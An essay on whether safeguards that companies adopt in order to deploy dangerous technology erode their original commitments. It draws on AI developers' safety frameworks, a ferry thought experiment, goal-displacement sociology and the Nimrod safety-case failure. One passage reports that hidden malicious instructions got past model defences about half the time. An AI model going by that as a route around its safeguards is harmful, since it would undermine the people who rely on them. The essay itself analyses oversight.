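# Do safety measures adopted to permit deployment erode the commitments behind them?

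## Commitments, safety measures and permission to deploy

Organisations that handle dangerous technology often promise not to use it while some danger remains uncontrolled. That promise, together with the purpose the organisation gave for it, is the original commitment. Later the organisation adopts a safety measure, which is a constraint, safeguard or procedure that controls the danger well enough for the work to go ahead. It then proceeds on the ground that the measure is in place. A promise to wait until the technology is safe permits this. The trouble is that the same organisation usually also designs the measure, judges whether it is good enough, and gains from going ahead.

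Suppose a bridge has a cracked girder, and the authority that runs it promises to keep lorries off until the bridge can carry them safely. Repairs are slow and hauliers complain, so the authority fits strain gauges and a barrier that drops when the readings get too high, then lets lorries cross again. This may be a perfectly good way to keep the promise. But two years later, with the girder still cracked, the engineers' weekly meeting may be about whether the gauges work, and someone may propose a higher limit because the barrier keeps holding up traffic and nothing has ever gone wrong. By then, hardly anyone at the meeting is discussing whether the bridge is strong enough, which is what the original commitment was about.

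Erosion occurs when a safety measure comes to justify conduct that the original commitment ruled out, and nobody has evidence that the conduct still serves the commitment's purpose. The questions of how often this happens and whether the safety measure causes it apply to many kinds of organisations. They have become pressing for companies that build advanced AI because these companies have written the three steps into public documents.

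The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gives the clearest short statement of the pattern. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, accepted this voluntary text. They undertook to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless they reduced it, and to explain what measures would keep the risk below that level. They would develop and deploy further "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". If no measure could achieve that, they would not develop or deploy the model. The companies assess the risks themselves, and they can change their approach as the science develops if they publish their reasons. This allows them to act on what they learn, but it also allows them to gradually weaken their commitments.

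### What it means to deploy a model

To deploy an AI model is to put it into use. People usually mean that the company releases the model, either by opening it to customers through an app or a programming interface, or by publishing its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download. But a company can also deploy a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines this as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it, once it is doing useful work there and is no longer just being developed.

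Internal use of a model can be riskier than public release. Customers get a model trained to refuse harmful requests and surrounded with filters. Kwon and Casper point out that staff often work with "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model read its private code, change experimental software or start training runs for other models. Outsiders see little of this, with no customers to complain and no independent researchers testing the model.

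*California SB 53* (2025), a law on the largest AI developers, defines "deploy" more narrowly, as making a model available to third parties. It covers extensive internal use separately. Developers must describe how they review risks before such use begins, and must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from it. The law does not define "extensively", as Kwon and Casper note. A promise not to deploy a model can therefore be narrower than it sounds, since a company could withhold the model from the public and still use it to write the company's own software.

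### Safety frameworks and if-then commitments

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk from its models. Anthropic (2023), which develops the Claude models, issued one of the earliest, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. At least twelve companies had similar policies by late 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an expert review commissioned by governments. Most frameworks focus on models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, or act autonomously in harmful ways.

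A typical framework centres on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers extra precautions. The developer runs evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to find out whether it has reached the threshold. The threshold is part of an if-then commitment. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), a primer from an American think tank, gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay deployment or development if it needs more time to prepare them.

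Suppose a developer called Larch tests each new model on twenty practice computer networks, each resembling a small firm's. If a model working alone can break into five or more of them, Larch's policy requires filters that block requests for help breaking into networks. The filters must stop at least 95 of 100 attempts by an outside team of testers to get past them, and Larch can't release the model until they do. The threshold is five networks, the required safeguard is a filter that meets the 95% standard, and the consequence of not having it is delay. Larch's next model breaks into eight networks, and the testers get past the filters 14 times in 100. Larch delays the release for two months while it rebuilds the filters, then releases the model once the testers get through only three times in 100.

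So far the safety measure has met the commitment. Suppose that half a year later people discover a new way around the filters, which now stop only 80 attempts in 100. Larch could withdraw the model, or it could note that no customer has yet caused any damage, lower the pass mark to 80, and keep its filters "in place". Whether the second choice is a lapse or a sensible correction depends on why Larch picked 95 and what it has learned since.

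Real thresholds are harder to apply than Larch's. The Carnegie Endowment primer considers a model that could act as an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction. The model would cross the threshold if it could give a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. "Substantial" might mean more than 10%. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier stand-ins, such as questions about biology and chemistry. If the model does badly on these, they infer that it would fail at the real task, but if it does well, they have to judge whether it would succeed. They can also build in a buffer by requiring safeguards once a model is near the threshold.

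Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had to make that judgement in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe how the three developers could no longer rule out that their new models might help someone make biological weapons, and released them with stronger security and monitoring as a precaution. This is a very clear example of the three-step pattern. It can be read as a promise kept, since the safeguards were in place before anyone had proved the danger, but the developers still released every one of the models.

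The consequences vary a good deal from one company to the next. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the next full edition of the same expert review, compared the frameworks then in force:

| Developer | Level of risk or capability | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Safeguards and security controls required |
| OpenAI | Critical | No further development until safeguards meet the standard |
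| Meta | High | No release |
| Meta | Critical | Development stops |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | No public deployment without appropriate safeguards |
| NVIDIA | Highest of five risk scores | Detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee |

If-then commitments, in a loose sense, range from rules that stop development to rules that only send a file to a committee. The strictest kind includes a pause commitment, a promise to stop training or release if the required safeguards are not ready. Some policies soften this with an escape clause, which lets the developer loosen its promise in stated circumstances. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends an escape clause for early voluntary commitments, to cover the case where a rival that has made no such promise is close to building more capable models, so that careful companies do not simply give up the lead to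 careless ones. The drawback is that the strength of the promise then depends partly on what competitors do.

### Who needs the promises to last

An early commitment helps developers plan. A company that expects to cross a threshold in two years knows roughly what it has to build by then, and Anthropic reported that its security and other safety teams had to hire heavily to have a reasonable chance of being ready. Commitments can also serve as political bargains. As the Carnegie Endowment primer points out, people who think dangerous capabilities are close and people who think they are decades away can sign the same if-then commitment, because the second group expects it to require little beyond testing. But if the developer rewrites the commitment once its condition is met, those who took the danger seriously get nothing in return for their support.

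In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* relays an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Later that year, Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A promise to pause is therefore neither necessary for a pause nor a guarantee of one. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, adds that the company's shares jumped on the news. That is only one day's trading, but it casts some doubt on the assumption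 that restraint always costs a developer money.

The pause came amid growing criticism from AI safety advocates whom Anthropic had once counted among its closest allies. The published text is one of the few things these critics can hold a company to, and companies keep changing it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) compared successive versions of the frameworks and found that 75% of the changes traced weakened or removed a commitment. That figure alone can't show whether companies were backing away from their commitments or revising them because of what they had learned, but it does explain why people outside the companies have started reading the frameworks closely.

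Governments have a more practical reason to care, because some now regulate through these documents. California law requires a large developer to publish a framework, comply with it, justify any material change within thirty days, and not mislead the public about its compliance. But the developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards, so if it weakens its framework and explains why, its legal duty to comply weakens too. In the European Union, signatories to a code of practice must also maintain a framework and give the regulator each update.

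The US federal government has relied on AI companies' promises. In September 2026 six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House pact on independent audits and internal controls. Duball reported it under the headline *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. By 3 December officials were setting dates for carrying it out. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to have an external auditor by the end of the year, and the companies "will aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by 31 January 2027.

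### The weak claim, the strong claim and the reply

The weak form of the erosion claim is that a safety measure adopted to permit deployment sometimes weakens the commitment behind it. One well-documented case is enough to establish that. The strong form is that such measures tend to weaken the commitment, which needs much more support because it is a claim about both what usually happens and what causes it. Someone defending it has to count the commitments that held as well as those that failed, and has to show that the measure contributed to the failures. Commitments can also fail because rivals are catching up, or because new managers never believed in them. Anthropic's stated reason for dropping its pledge was competition. If competition is the whole explanation, the case is evidence that a commitment was broken, but it doesn't support the claim that safety measures erode commitments.

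The opposing view is that a safeguard is how a company carries out its commitment, because AI developers promised not to deploy powerful models without protection. Hardly any promised never to deploy them at all. On this view, without the safeguard, the company would probably release the same model with less protection. The precautions of 2025 fit this view well, as does the fact that an if-then commitment gives a company a reason to pay for security before it strictly needs it.

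Defenders of the opposing view cannot assume that a safeguard works just because it is in place. Bengio and colleagues found that, in tests developers reported for models released up to July 2025, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input got past its defences about half the time when they had ten tries. Bengio and colleagues also found in 2026 that outside checks on whether companies follow their own frameworks were still limited, and they cite an earlier study which found that companies had kept previous voluntary promises unevenly.

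Much of the disagreement is about what the organisation would have done without the measure, which nobody can observe directly. If it would have deployed anyway, even an imperfect measure is a gain. If it would have held back, the measure is what allowed the dangerous deployment, and its quality matters a great deal. AI developers have published safety frameworks only since 2023, a short record, so part of the evidence has to come from older experience in other fields. Organisational history includes firms and public agencies whose staff kept following a safety procedure after forgetting its purpose, or granted exceptions until the limit itself had moved. Safety engineers have measured how people behave once they have a safeguard, including whether they take more risk because of it. Military doctrine includes cases in which armed forces adopted a safeguard so that they could keep using or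 preparing a dangerous force within their stated rules, and the safeguard then began to shape those rules.

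## What counts as erosion and what does not

A company that loosens one of its own safety rules may have learned something, or it may have forgotten why it had the rule. The new rule can read exactly the same either way, so the difference has to lie in how the company got there. A change counts as erosion only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The original commitment rules out an activity, at least in some circumstances, for the sake of a purpose.
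2. The organisation adopts a safety measure so that the activity can go ahead within the commitment.
3. The activity later goes ahead in circumstances that the commitment ruled out, and the organisation gives the measure as its reason.
4. No evidence has appeared that the makers of the commitment would have accepted as showing that its purpose is still served.

The condition about evidence is the hardest to apply. It refers to the makers of the commitment because the present managers may already treat the measure as proof of safety, which is what is in doubt. But the makers may have left, never said what would change their minds, or been too stubborn to accept good evidence. A sensible solution is to ask what would show that the purpose they gave was being met. This is easy if they wrote the test down in advance. Otherwise it takes judgement, and reasonable people will sometimes disagree.

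### One ferry and five reasons to sail

Suppose a company runs a ferry to an island across exposed water. After several passengers break bones on a rough crossing, the directors vow never to sail in winds above force 7 on the Beaufort scale, a near gale of up to 33 knots. They explain that the risk to passengers at force 7 is the most they can accept. The ship still rolls unpleasantly at force 7, so the company fits stabilisers, fins under the hull that counter the roll, and runs a full timetable in all the weather the vow allows. Two winters later the ship leaves harbour in force 9, a strong gale of 41 to 47 knots.

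| Why the ferry sails at force 9 | Does the company cite the stabilisers? | Is the purpose still served? | What to call it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials show that passengers now face less risk than they used to at force 7 | Yes, with evidence | Yes | Justified revision |
| The ship has stabilisers | Yes, without evidence | Nobody knows | Erosion |
| The company wants the fares and hides the sailing | No | Nobody knows | Breach |
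| A new breakwater shelters the whole route | No | Yes, because the hazard has gone | Fulfilment |
| A rival sails in any weather | No | Only if passengers would otherwise take a worse ship | Abandonment under competition |

A trial has to compare the risk at force 9 with stabilisers to the risk at force 7 without them. Suppose that at force 7, before the stabilisers, two passengers in every 10,000 were seriously hurt, and that at force 9 the figure would be eight without stabilisers and four with them. The company could truthfully announce that its stabilisers halve the risk of sailing in a strong gale, but its passengers would still face twice the risk that the directors had agreed to accept. To justify the revision, the trial has to show a figure of two or less at force 9. It should also cover engine failure, since ordinary fins work only while the ship is moving.

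When the company sails on the strength of the stabilisers alone, the ship and the sea may be the same as in the case with good trials, and the crossing just as safe. But the decision to sail isn't justified. Neither a winter of safe crossings nor an accident would therefore show whether there was erosion. If the company ran its trials the following year and they went well, it would be justified in sailing from then on, but it would still have taken a chance with the previous winter's passengers.

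Breach is easier to deal with than erosion. A company that sails secretly and writes "force 7" in the log still treats the vow as the standard, at least in public, and will probably apologise if a passenger's video gets out. After erosion, nobody apologises, because the people responsible believe they have kept the vow. The two can occur together, for instance if the captain falsifies the log and tells himself the stabilisers make it all right.

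Competition can produce a real safety argument as well as an excuse. If the rival's ship is older and worse, each islander who switches to the safer ferry is better off, even at force 9. Anthropic made this kind of argument for dropping its pause pledge, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, when it said that less responsible developers could otherwise take the lead. To support such an argument, the ferry company would have to show that its passengers would otherwise have crossed with the rival, and that the rival would have kept sailing whatever the first company did, neither of which sea trials can establish.

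Companies often give several reasons, and the directors might mention both the rival and the stabilisers in one press release. The stabilisers contributed to the loss of the commitment only if the company would have stayed in port without them. Meeting minutes and earlier drafts may help outsiders judge whether it would have.

### A charity that ran out of polio

An organisation that fulfils its commitment still has staff, money and supporters, and it may look for something else to do. The best-known study of this is *The Volunteers* (1957), in which the sociologist David Sills examined the local volunteers of the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, an American charity set up in 1938 to fight polio. By 1957 the charity had largely achieved its aim. According to the official history of the March of Dimes, as the charity is now called, it funded Jonas Salk's work on a vaccine, 1.8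 million schoolchildren took part in the 1954 trial, and the authorities licensed the vaccine on 12 April 1955. New polio cases then fell from tens of thousands a year to a handful.

Sills therefore had a rare chance to study a charity that was about to achieve its goal. In *The Volunteers*, he predicted that it would adapt, because its volunteers had already turned it into something broader than a campaign against one disease. It did so in July 1958, when its president, Basil O'Connor, announced that it would now work to prevent birth defects. *Voluntary Associations*, a later encyclopedia article by Banton and Sills, reported that the charity was still doing well in 1967.

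The sociologist Peter Blau had named this process the succession of goals in 1955. An organisation that has achieved its goal adopts a new one, to give its members a reason to stay and to justify its existence. Goal succession and erosion can look alike, since in both an organisation ends up doing something its founders never mentioned. But the polio charity had never promised not to work on birth defects, and it did not use the vaccine to justify doing anything it had once ruled out. Sills also distinguished succession from goal displacement, in which members come to treat the organisation's procedures as its goal.

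The charity's motives were not entirely selfless. O'Connor had been preparing the next move for five years before he announced it, so he must have begun before the vaccine trial. According to recollections published by Columbia University, the press quoted him on the day of the victory over polio as saying that the charity was considering mental health. It later used opinion polls to help choose a cause. This suggests that the charity wanted a new cause and was fairly flexible about which one, but the fight against polio did not suffer for it. But the charity had also promised to help people whom polio had already paralysed, and the vaccine did nothing for them. If the charity had cited the vaccine as a reason to stop helping them, it could hardly have claimed to have fulfilled its commitment.

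Complete success of this kind is unusual. More often, as Sills notes, the world changes and the goal becomes irrelevant or impossible to reach. The Townsend Organization campaigned in the 1930s for national pensions for old people. When the Depression ended and private pension plans spread, it turned to providing recreation for the elderly and supported itself by retail sales. It hadn't achieved its goal, but no safety measure had displaced the goal either, so its drift from that purpose is neither fulfilment nor erosion in the sense used here.

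### Ten small revisions

The ferry's limit in the example went from force 7 to force 9 in one jump, so the change is easy to see. Suppose instead that the directors raise the limit by about a knot and a half every spring. Each time, they note that the stabilisers are coping well, run a trial, and find no clear difference in risk between the new limit and last year's. After ten springs the ship sails in winds of 47 knots. Every director could defend every vote, but the people who made the vow would have refused the whole series of increases if they had seen it at the start.

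This can happen even when all the trials are honest. In the stabiliser example, suppose the risk at the original limit is one serious injury per 10,000 passengers, half of what the directors were prepared to accept. Each revision raises the risk by 15%, but the trials can detect only rises of 20% or more, so none of them detects the increase. The fifth revision takes the risk past the accepted level, though to everyone at the meeting it looks the same as the fourth. After ten revisions, the risk is about four times the original (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05) and twice what the directors had accepted.

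*The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a purer version of this problem. A man agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body, controlled by a dial that runs from 0 to 1000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or turn it up by one setting and collect $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always seems to have a good reason to take the money. At 1000 he has $10 million and is in so much pain that he would give it all back to be rid of the device. He isn't missing any information, because he can try out the settings every week before he decides.

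Quinn answered that the man should choose a reasonable stopping point at the start and change it only if he learns something new. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that this can't explain what is wrong with a man who never makes a plan and takes the money every week until he is in agony. White instead judges the man by the plan it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted it.

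The objection still matters for an organisation with a published commitment, because founders seldom write down how far later managers may move a limit in total, so there is usually no plan on that question. White's approach fills the gap. Directors who had thought about it at the start would have insisted on comparing every proposed limit with the risk they first accepted, not only with last year's limit. The ferry company's new information each spring does not justify its changes, even on Quinn's view, because it bore only on the comparison with last year's limit.

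White also discusses Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman's proposal that a pattern of choices can be irrational even though no single choice in it is. Their proposal concerns vague goals, such as a fairly painless life, where no particular step makes the difference between success and failure. Most safety commitments are closer to this than to the ferry with its exact figures, because their makers specified only that the risk should be "acceptable" or "low". Ten revisions can together erode such a commitment even though nobody can identify a single revision that did.

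The evidence therefore has to cover the total change from the original commitment to the present one. A single trial at 47 knots, judged against the risk the directors first accepted, would have revealed the problem that ten trials missed. Readers of an AI developer's safety framework can make the ferry company's mistake if they compare each version only with the one before.

Force 7 was an arbitrary number to begin with, but it doesn't follow that moving it a little can't matter. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) points out that people often settle on a salient figure, such as 2°C of global warming. Their reasons for it are usually too vague to rule out a slightly higher one. The philosopher writing there would take £50,000 for an occasional ache in the arm and thinks £40,000 or £60,000 would be reasonable too. But it is still reasonable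 to pick one figure and keep to it. The argument that the limit is arbitrary applies equally at 33, 40 and 47 knots, so it doesn't support any of them.

### A vow with a revision clause

Commitments often allow for their own revision. Suppose the ferry company's vow had ended with "The company may revise this limit as it learns more", and the directors then held a proper vote, raised the limit to force 9 and published the result. This would not be a breach, because they had openly kept the power to revise the limit. But having that power does not give them a reason to use it. If their only reason was that the ship has stabilisers, and they had learned nothing about how safe the ship is at force 9, all four conditions for erosion would still hold. Erosion can therefore happen within the rules, which makes it hard to challenge.

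However, if the company may change the limit at any time and for any reason, the commitment is little more than a description of its present plans. It rules nothing out, so there is nothing to erode. People disagree about which kind of document Anthropic's RSP was. Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, stresses in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company could always revise it. Some commenters on the post object that a promise its maker can change at will is no promise.

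An escape clause is narrower than a general power to revise. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes one from the second version of the RSP. It allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent ones. Anthropic then had to acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. A company that uses such a clause in the circumstances it describes, and does what it requires in return, has kept its commitment as written. The clause doesn't excuse changes made for other reasons.

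### What the company owes to people who relied on it

A more basic objection to all this is that it treats old promises with too much respect. The ferry's directors cared about wind speed only because they cared about passengers, so if stabilisers protect passengers better than a wind limit does, the limit no longer binds anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes John Rawls's distinction between rules that define an activity and rules of thumb, which summarise what has usually worked. The rules that define a home run are of the first kind, because a player can't drop them and still be playing baseball. If the vow is a rule of thumb, it should give way as soon as something works better. Karnofsky adds that when a field changes fast, a binding commitment can force a company to do things that don't help safety, and its staff may then try to satisfy the letter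 of the rule and forget its spirit.

Much of this objection is right, which is why justified revision has to be possible. But it assumes that a better means has appeared, when often there is only a device that its buyer hopes is better. A rule of thumb is also most useful when people are badly placed to judge, as the directors are with a full ship waiting at the quay and fares to refund. They may have committed themselves in advance for that reason.

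The objection also leaves out everyone except the directors. Because of the vow, the island's school lets children cross without an adult, and a man with a bad hip takes a job on the mainland. The harbour authority drops its plan for a legal wind limit, since the company already has one. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that, unlike the duty not to harm people, the duty to keep a promise is owed only to those who received the promise. It also describes Joseph Raz's view that promises are valuable partly for the relations of trust and dependence they make possible. On this view, finding a better way to protect passengers meets the company's own goal but not its obligation to the school or the harbour authority.

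Philosophers disagree about why a promise creates an obligation. *The value of a promise* (1992) sets out two traditional answers: that it is wrong to disappoint expectations the promiser has raised, and that people have acted on the promise and stand to lose by it. A passenger who believed the vow but would have bought a ticket anyway has a complaint on the first account and a weak one at best on the second, while the harbour authority has a complaint on both.

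None of this obliges the company to stay in port at force 9 for ever. It more likely owes an explanation and enough notice for the school to change its arrangements and the harbour authority to pass its rule, even if its trials were excellent. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of Anthropic's change of policy. He thinks Anthropic was right to admit openly that it would not keep its earlier commitments, and he reports that essentially nobody wanted it to keep them purely because it had made them. He still holds it answerable for breaking promises that people had relied on.

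Whether people relied on a promise is a question of fact. A commenter on Karnofsky's post claimed that people had made career decisions because of the RSP. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in this, but that he had seen surprisingly few specifics about who had promised what, or who had made plans because of it. It is fair to ask for specifics, but people who take a job or drop a campaign because of a company's promise don't usually record the reason publicly.

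Erosion is particularly hard on people who rely on a commitment, because they are unlikely to hear about it. A company that knowingly revises its vow can announce the change. But if the ferry's managers sincerely believe that the stabilisers keep the old vow, they see no change to report, so the school goes on sending the children across alone.

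## When carrying out the procedure replaces the goal

People who follow a safety procedure carefully for years can come to equate following it with being safe. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic explanation in a 1940 essay on bureaucracy, reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (1957). He wasn't writing specifically about safety, and he thought the problem starts with something organisations are right to want.

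A large organisation works only if its staff behave predictably, because a clerk in one office has to rely on what clerks in other offices will do. It therefore needs rules, and the discipline to follow them even when they are inconvenient. Merton argued that this discipline depends on officials feeling devoted to their duties and keenly aware of the limits of their authority. The pressure on them to feel this way is often stronger than the work requires. Merton compared the surplus to the extra strength an engineer builds into the supports of a bridge.

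The surplus leads officials to transfer their devotion from the organisation's aims to the particular actions the rules require, so that a rule that began as a means becomes an end in itself. This is called goal displacement. When a case comes up that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, officials apply the rule anyway, even if that defeats its purpose. They seldom notice that anything has gone wrong, because by then the rule has symbolic value for them.

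Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot of Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen declared in 1927 that he meant to become an American citizen, which required five years' continuous residence in the United States. The naturalisation bureau ruled that going to Antarctica had interrupted his residence, although he had gone on a ship flying the American flag, as a member of an American expedition, to a base in territory that Americans claimed. The bureau said it could not treat the base as American soil without trespassing on international questions.

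Officials who expect a pension and promotion by seniority have good reason to be cautious about breaking rules, which helps keep this attachment in place. Merton thought self-interest was only part of the explanation, because people also take pride in doing a job the established way. He noted that even pickpockets delight in the risky feat of emptying a left front trouser pocket.

The officials in Balchen's case were too strict, whereas erosion makes an organisation too lenient. Attachment to a rule can produce either result, depending on what the rule is for. An official attached to a prohibition will refuse too much. But if the rule sets out steps that end in permission, the official will grant it once the steps are complete, whether or not they have shown anything. Safety measures that organisations adopt so that they can go ahead usually end in permission. Merton's essay describes how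 a safety measure could erode a commitment, but he did not count how often any of this happens, so the essay gives no evidence that it is common.

### A concession in the Tennessee Valley

An organisation can also lose a goal that its staff still remember. Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) shows how this happened at the Tennessee Valley Authority. Congress had set up the federal agency in 1933 to build dams, control floods, generate power and restore the land in a poor part of the American South. Many local people distrusted it. To win them over, the agency handed much of its farm programme to the valley's agricultural colleges and their county agents, whom farmers already knew. Selznick called this co-optation, which means bringing outsiders into an organisation's decision-making to head off a threat to its stability or existence.

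The outsiders had aims of their own. The colleges were close to the better-off farmers and their lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation, and the colleges' allies inside the agency opposed public ownership of land. At Norris, its first reservoir, the agency had bought outright some 121,000 acres more than it needed for the reservoir. At later reservoirs, particularly Kentucky, it left as much land as possible in private hands and bought only the right to flood some of it. Selznick blamed the change on the influence of the agricultural interests. But educational work with the families who had to move also played some part, and buying less land was easier on those families, so it would be unfair to attribute the whole change to the concession.

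The concession was political and unrelated to safety, so this isn't erosion in the sense used here. But an organisation that hands its safety work to outsiders runs a similar risk, since the outsiders may care more about finishing the job or keeping the customer than about safety.

Warner and Havens (1968) argued in *Goal displacement and the intangibility of organizational goals* that intangible goals are the easiest to displace. A charity that aims to feed 500 people a day can check every evening whether it has done so. If it aims instead to "strengthen rural life", its staff can't tell whether a week went well, and they will tend to judge themselves by what they can count, such as members, meetings and money raised. Safety presents the same problem because success consists of accidents that don't happen, so an engineer can count the hazards she has ticked off this month but not the crashes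 she has prevented.

### Lifejackets nobody counted, and lifejackets that don't work

An organisation can also keep a procedure that its staff know has little to do with its work. John Meyer and Brian Rowan explained in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many policies because funders, regulators and the public expect a respectable organisation to have them. If a policy doesn't suit the work, the staff keep it on paper and carry on as before. Close inspection would expose the gap, so people avoid it. A hospital, for example, would rather report how many patients it has treated than how many it has cured. People also assume that their colleagues are acting in good faith.

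This is decoupling, and Meyer and Rowan mainly had in mind a gap between policy and practice. In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (2012), Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell drew attention to another gap, between practice and result, in which staff carry out the policy but it does little to achieve its purpose.

Suppose the ferry company requires the mate to count the lifejackets before every sailing. If he writes "300" in the log without leaving the bridge, he is breaking the policy, and a surprise inspection would catch him. If he counts all 300 every morning but the straps have rotted, he is following the policy and the passengers are no safer. He would pass the same inspection unless the inspector happened to pull on a strap.

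Bromley and Powell thought gaps between practice and result were becoming more common, because outsiders now demand so many audits and reports that organisations find it hard to ignore their own policies. Staff then put effort into activities that nobody has shown to work. If Bromley and Powell are right, an audit can make a company follow its safety policy more faithfully without making anyone safer. The external audits that six AI companies agreed to in September 2026 could have this effect if the auditors check only that the companies follow their policies.

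### What a safety case is and why the RAF needed one

British engineers use safety cases, which are meant to prevent both gaps. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It has to cover what the system is, what could go wrong, how bad that could be, what anyone has done or could do about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway.

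For example, the claim might be that a fire in a certain compartment would not destroy an aircraft. The argument would be that detectors would notice the fire and extinguishers would put it out in time. The evidence would be test records and drawings showing that the compartment has detectors and extinguishers. A reader can then challenge any part of this, for instance by objecting that the extinguishers may be too slow or may not be there.

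Safety cases became common in Britain because detailed rules could not keep up with technology. Until 1974, regulators mostly wrote rules for each industry after its accidents. The Health and Safety at Work Act of that year set general goals instead, and it became usual for operators in high-risk industries to show for themselves how they met those goals. Regulations brought safety cases to the offshore oil industry after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, in which explosions and fires on a North Sea platform killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the inquiry, described the safety case as a way for the operator to demonstrate "to itself" that its activities are safe.

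Military aircraft do inherently dangerous work in changing conditions, and the Ministry of Defence both creates the risk and regulates it. In September 2002, new regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft.

### The Nimrod

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force had flown since 1969. Its designers had run the cross-feed duct, which carried very hot air, through a compartment low in the fuselage. The manufacturer added an air-conditioning pack that used the duct in about 1979, and a permanent in-flight refuelling system in about 1989. Fuel could then overflow during refuelling, run back along the fuselage, seep into the compartment and meet a pipe at about 400 degrees. Engineers had not seen that the combination of these features was dangerous.

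The safety case was the best chance to find it. BAE Systems, the successor to the aircraft's manufacturer, did the first two phases between 2001 and 2004. The ministry's own Nimrod project team did the third and finished in 2005, while QinetiQ, a defence technology company, acted as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister and later a judge, led the official inquiry, which published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). His executive summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes the safety case as "a lamentable job from start to finish".

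BAE Systems handed over its work with 40% of the hazards still "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire hazard from the hot duct, was in both groups. For many of the open hazards, the company had only vaguely recommended more work. Haddon-Cave found that its representatives deliberately did not tell the customer how many hazards they had left in this state. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover took place "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". QinetiQ's staff signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. The ministry's team, which had put a fairly junior person in charge, did not read them carefully. It later went through the outstanding hazards itself and marked H73 "Tolerable".

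Anyone who worked on the aircraft could have found mistakes in it. The Military Aviation Authority's manual lists several:

| What the authors of the safety case wrote | What was true |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and suppress a fire in the compartment | The compartment had no such system |
| Crews used the hot duct only when starting the engines | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
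| Insulation kept the duct's surface cooler than the air inside | The insulation had gaps, and some parts of the ducting had none |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 the operational aircraft had a leak about once a fortnight |

But hardly anyone at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, knew the safety case existed. The complete version was available only on one computer terminal at a BAE Systems site in Chadderton.

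On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the compartment to fight the fire, and the aircraft exploded, killing all 14 people on board. It is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed, and that the valve that released the fuel and the duct that ignited it were both working as designed.

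Haddon-Cave concluded that a safety case prepared with proper skill, care and attention would have prevented the loss of Nimrod XV230. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted full responsibility for failings in how it applied its own procedures and apologised for them.

### Was it erosion?

The Nimrod safety case is an example of policy decoupled from practice. It doesn't fit Merton's theory, because his officials are devoted to the rules, and the people who produced the safety case kept breaking them. The ministry's team didn't follow its own safety plan, and QinetiQ's sign-off was contrary to regulations. Writing the safety case was just paperwork to the people involved because, according to Haddon-Cave, they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying.

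His wider complaint about military safety cases is closer to the case of the rotten straps. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft compiled enormous files of old design documents. Auditors then checked that everyone had followed the process, and seldom asked whether the argument was any good. A few years earlier, a former inspector had made much the same complaint about the railways, telling Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash that auditors tended to "chase paper trails".

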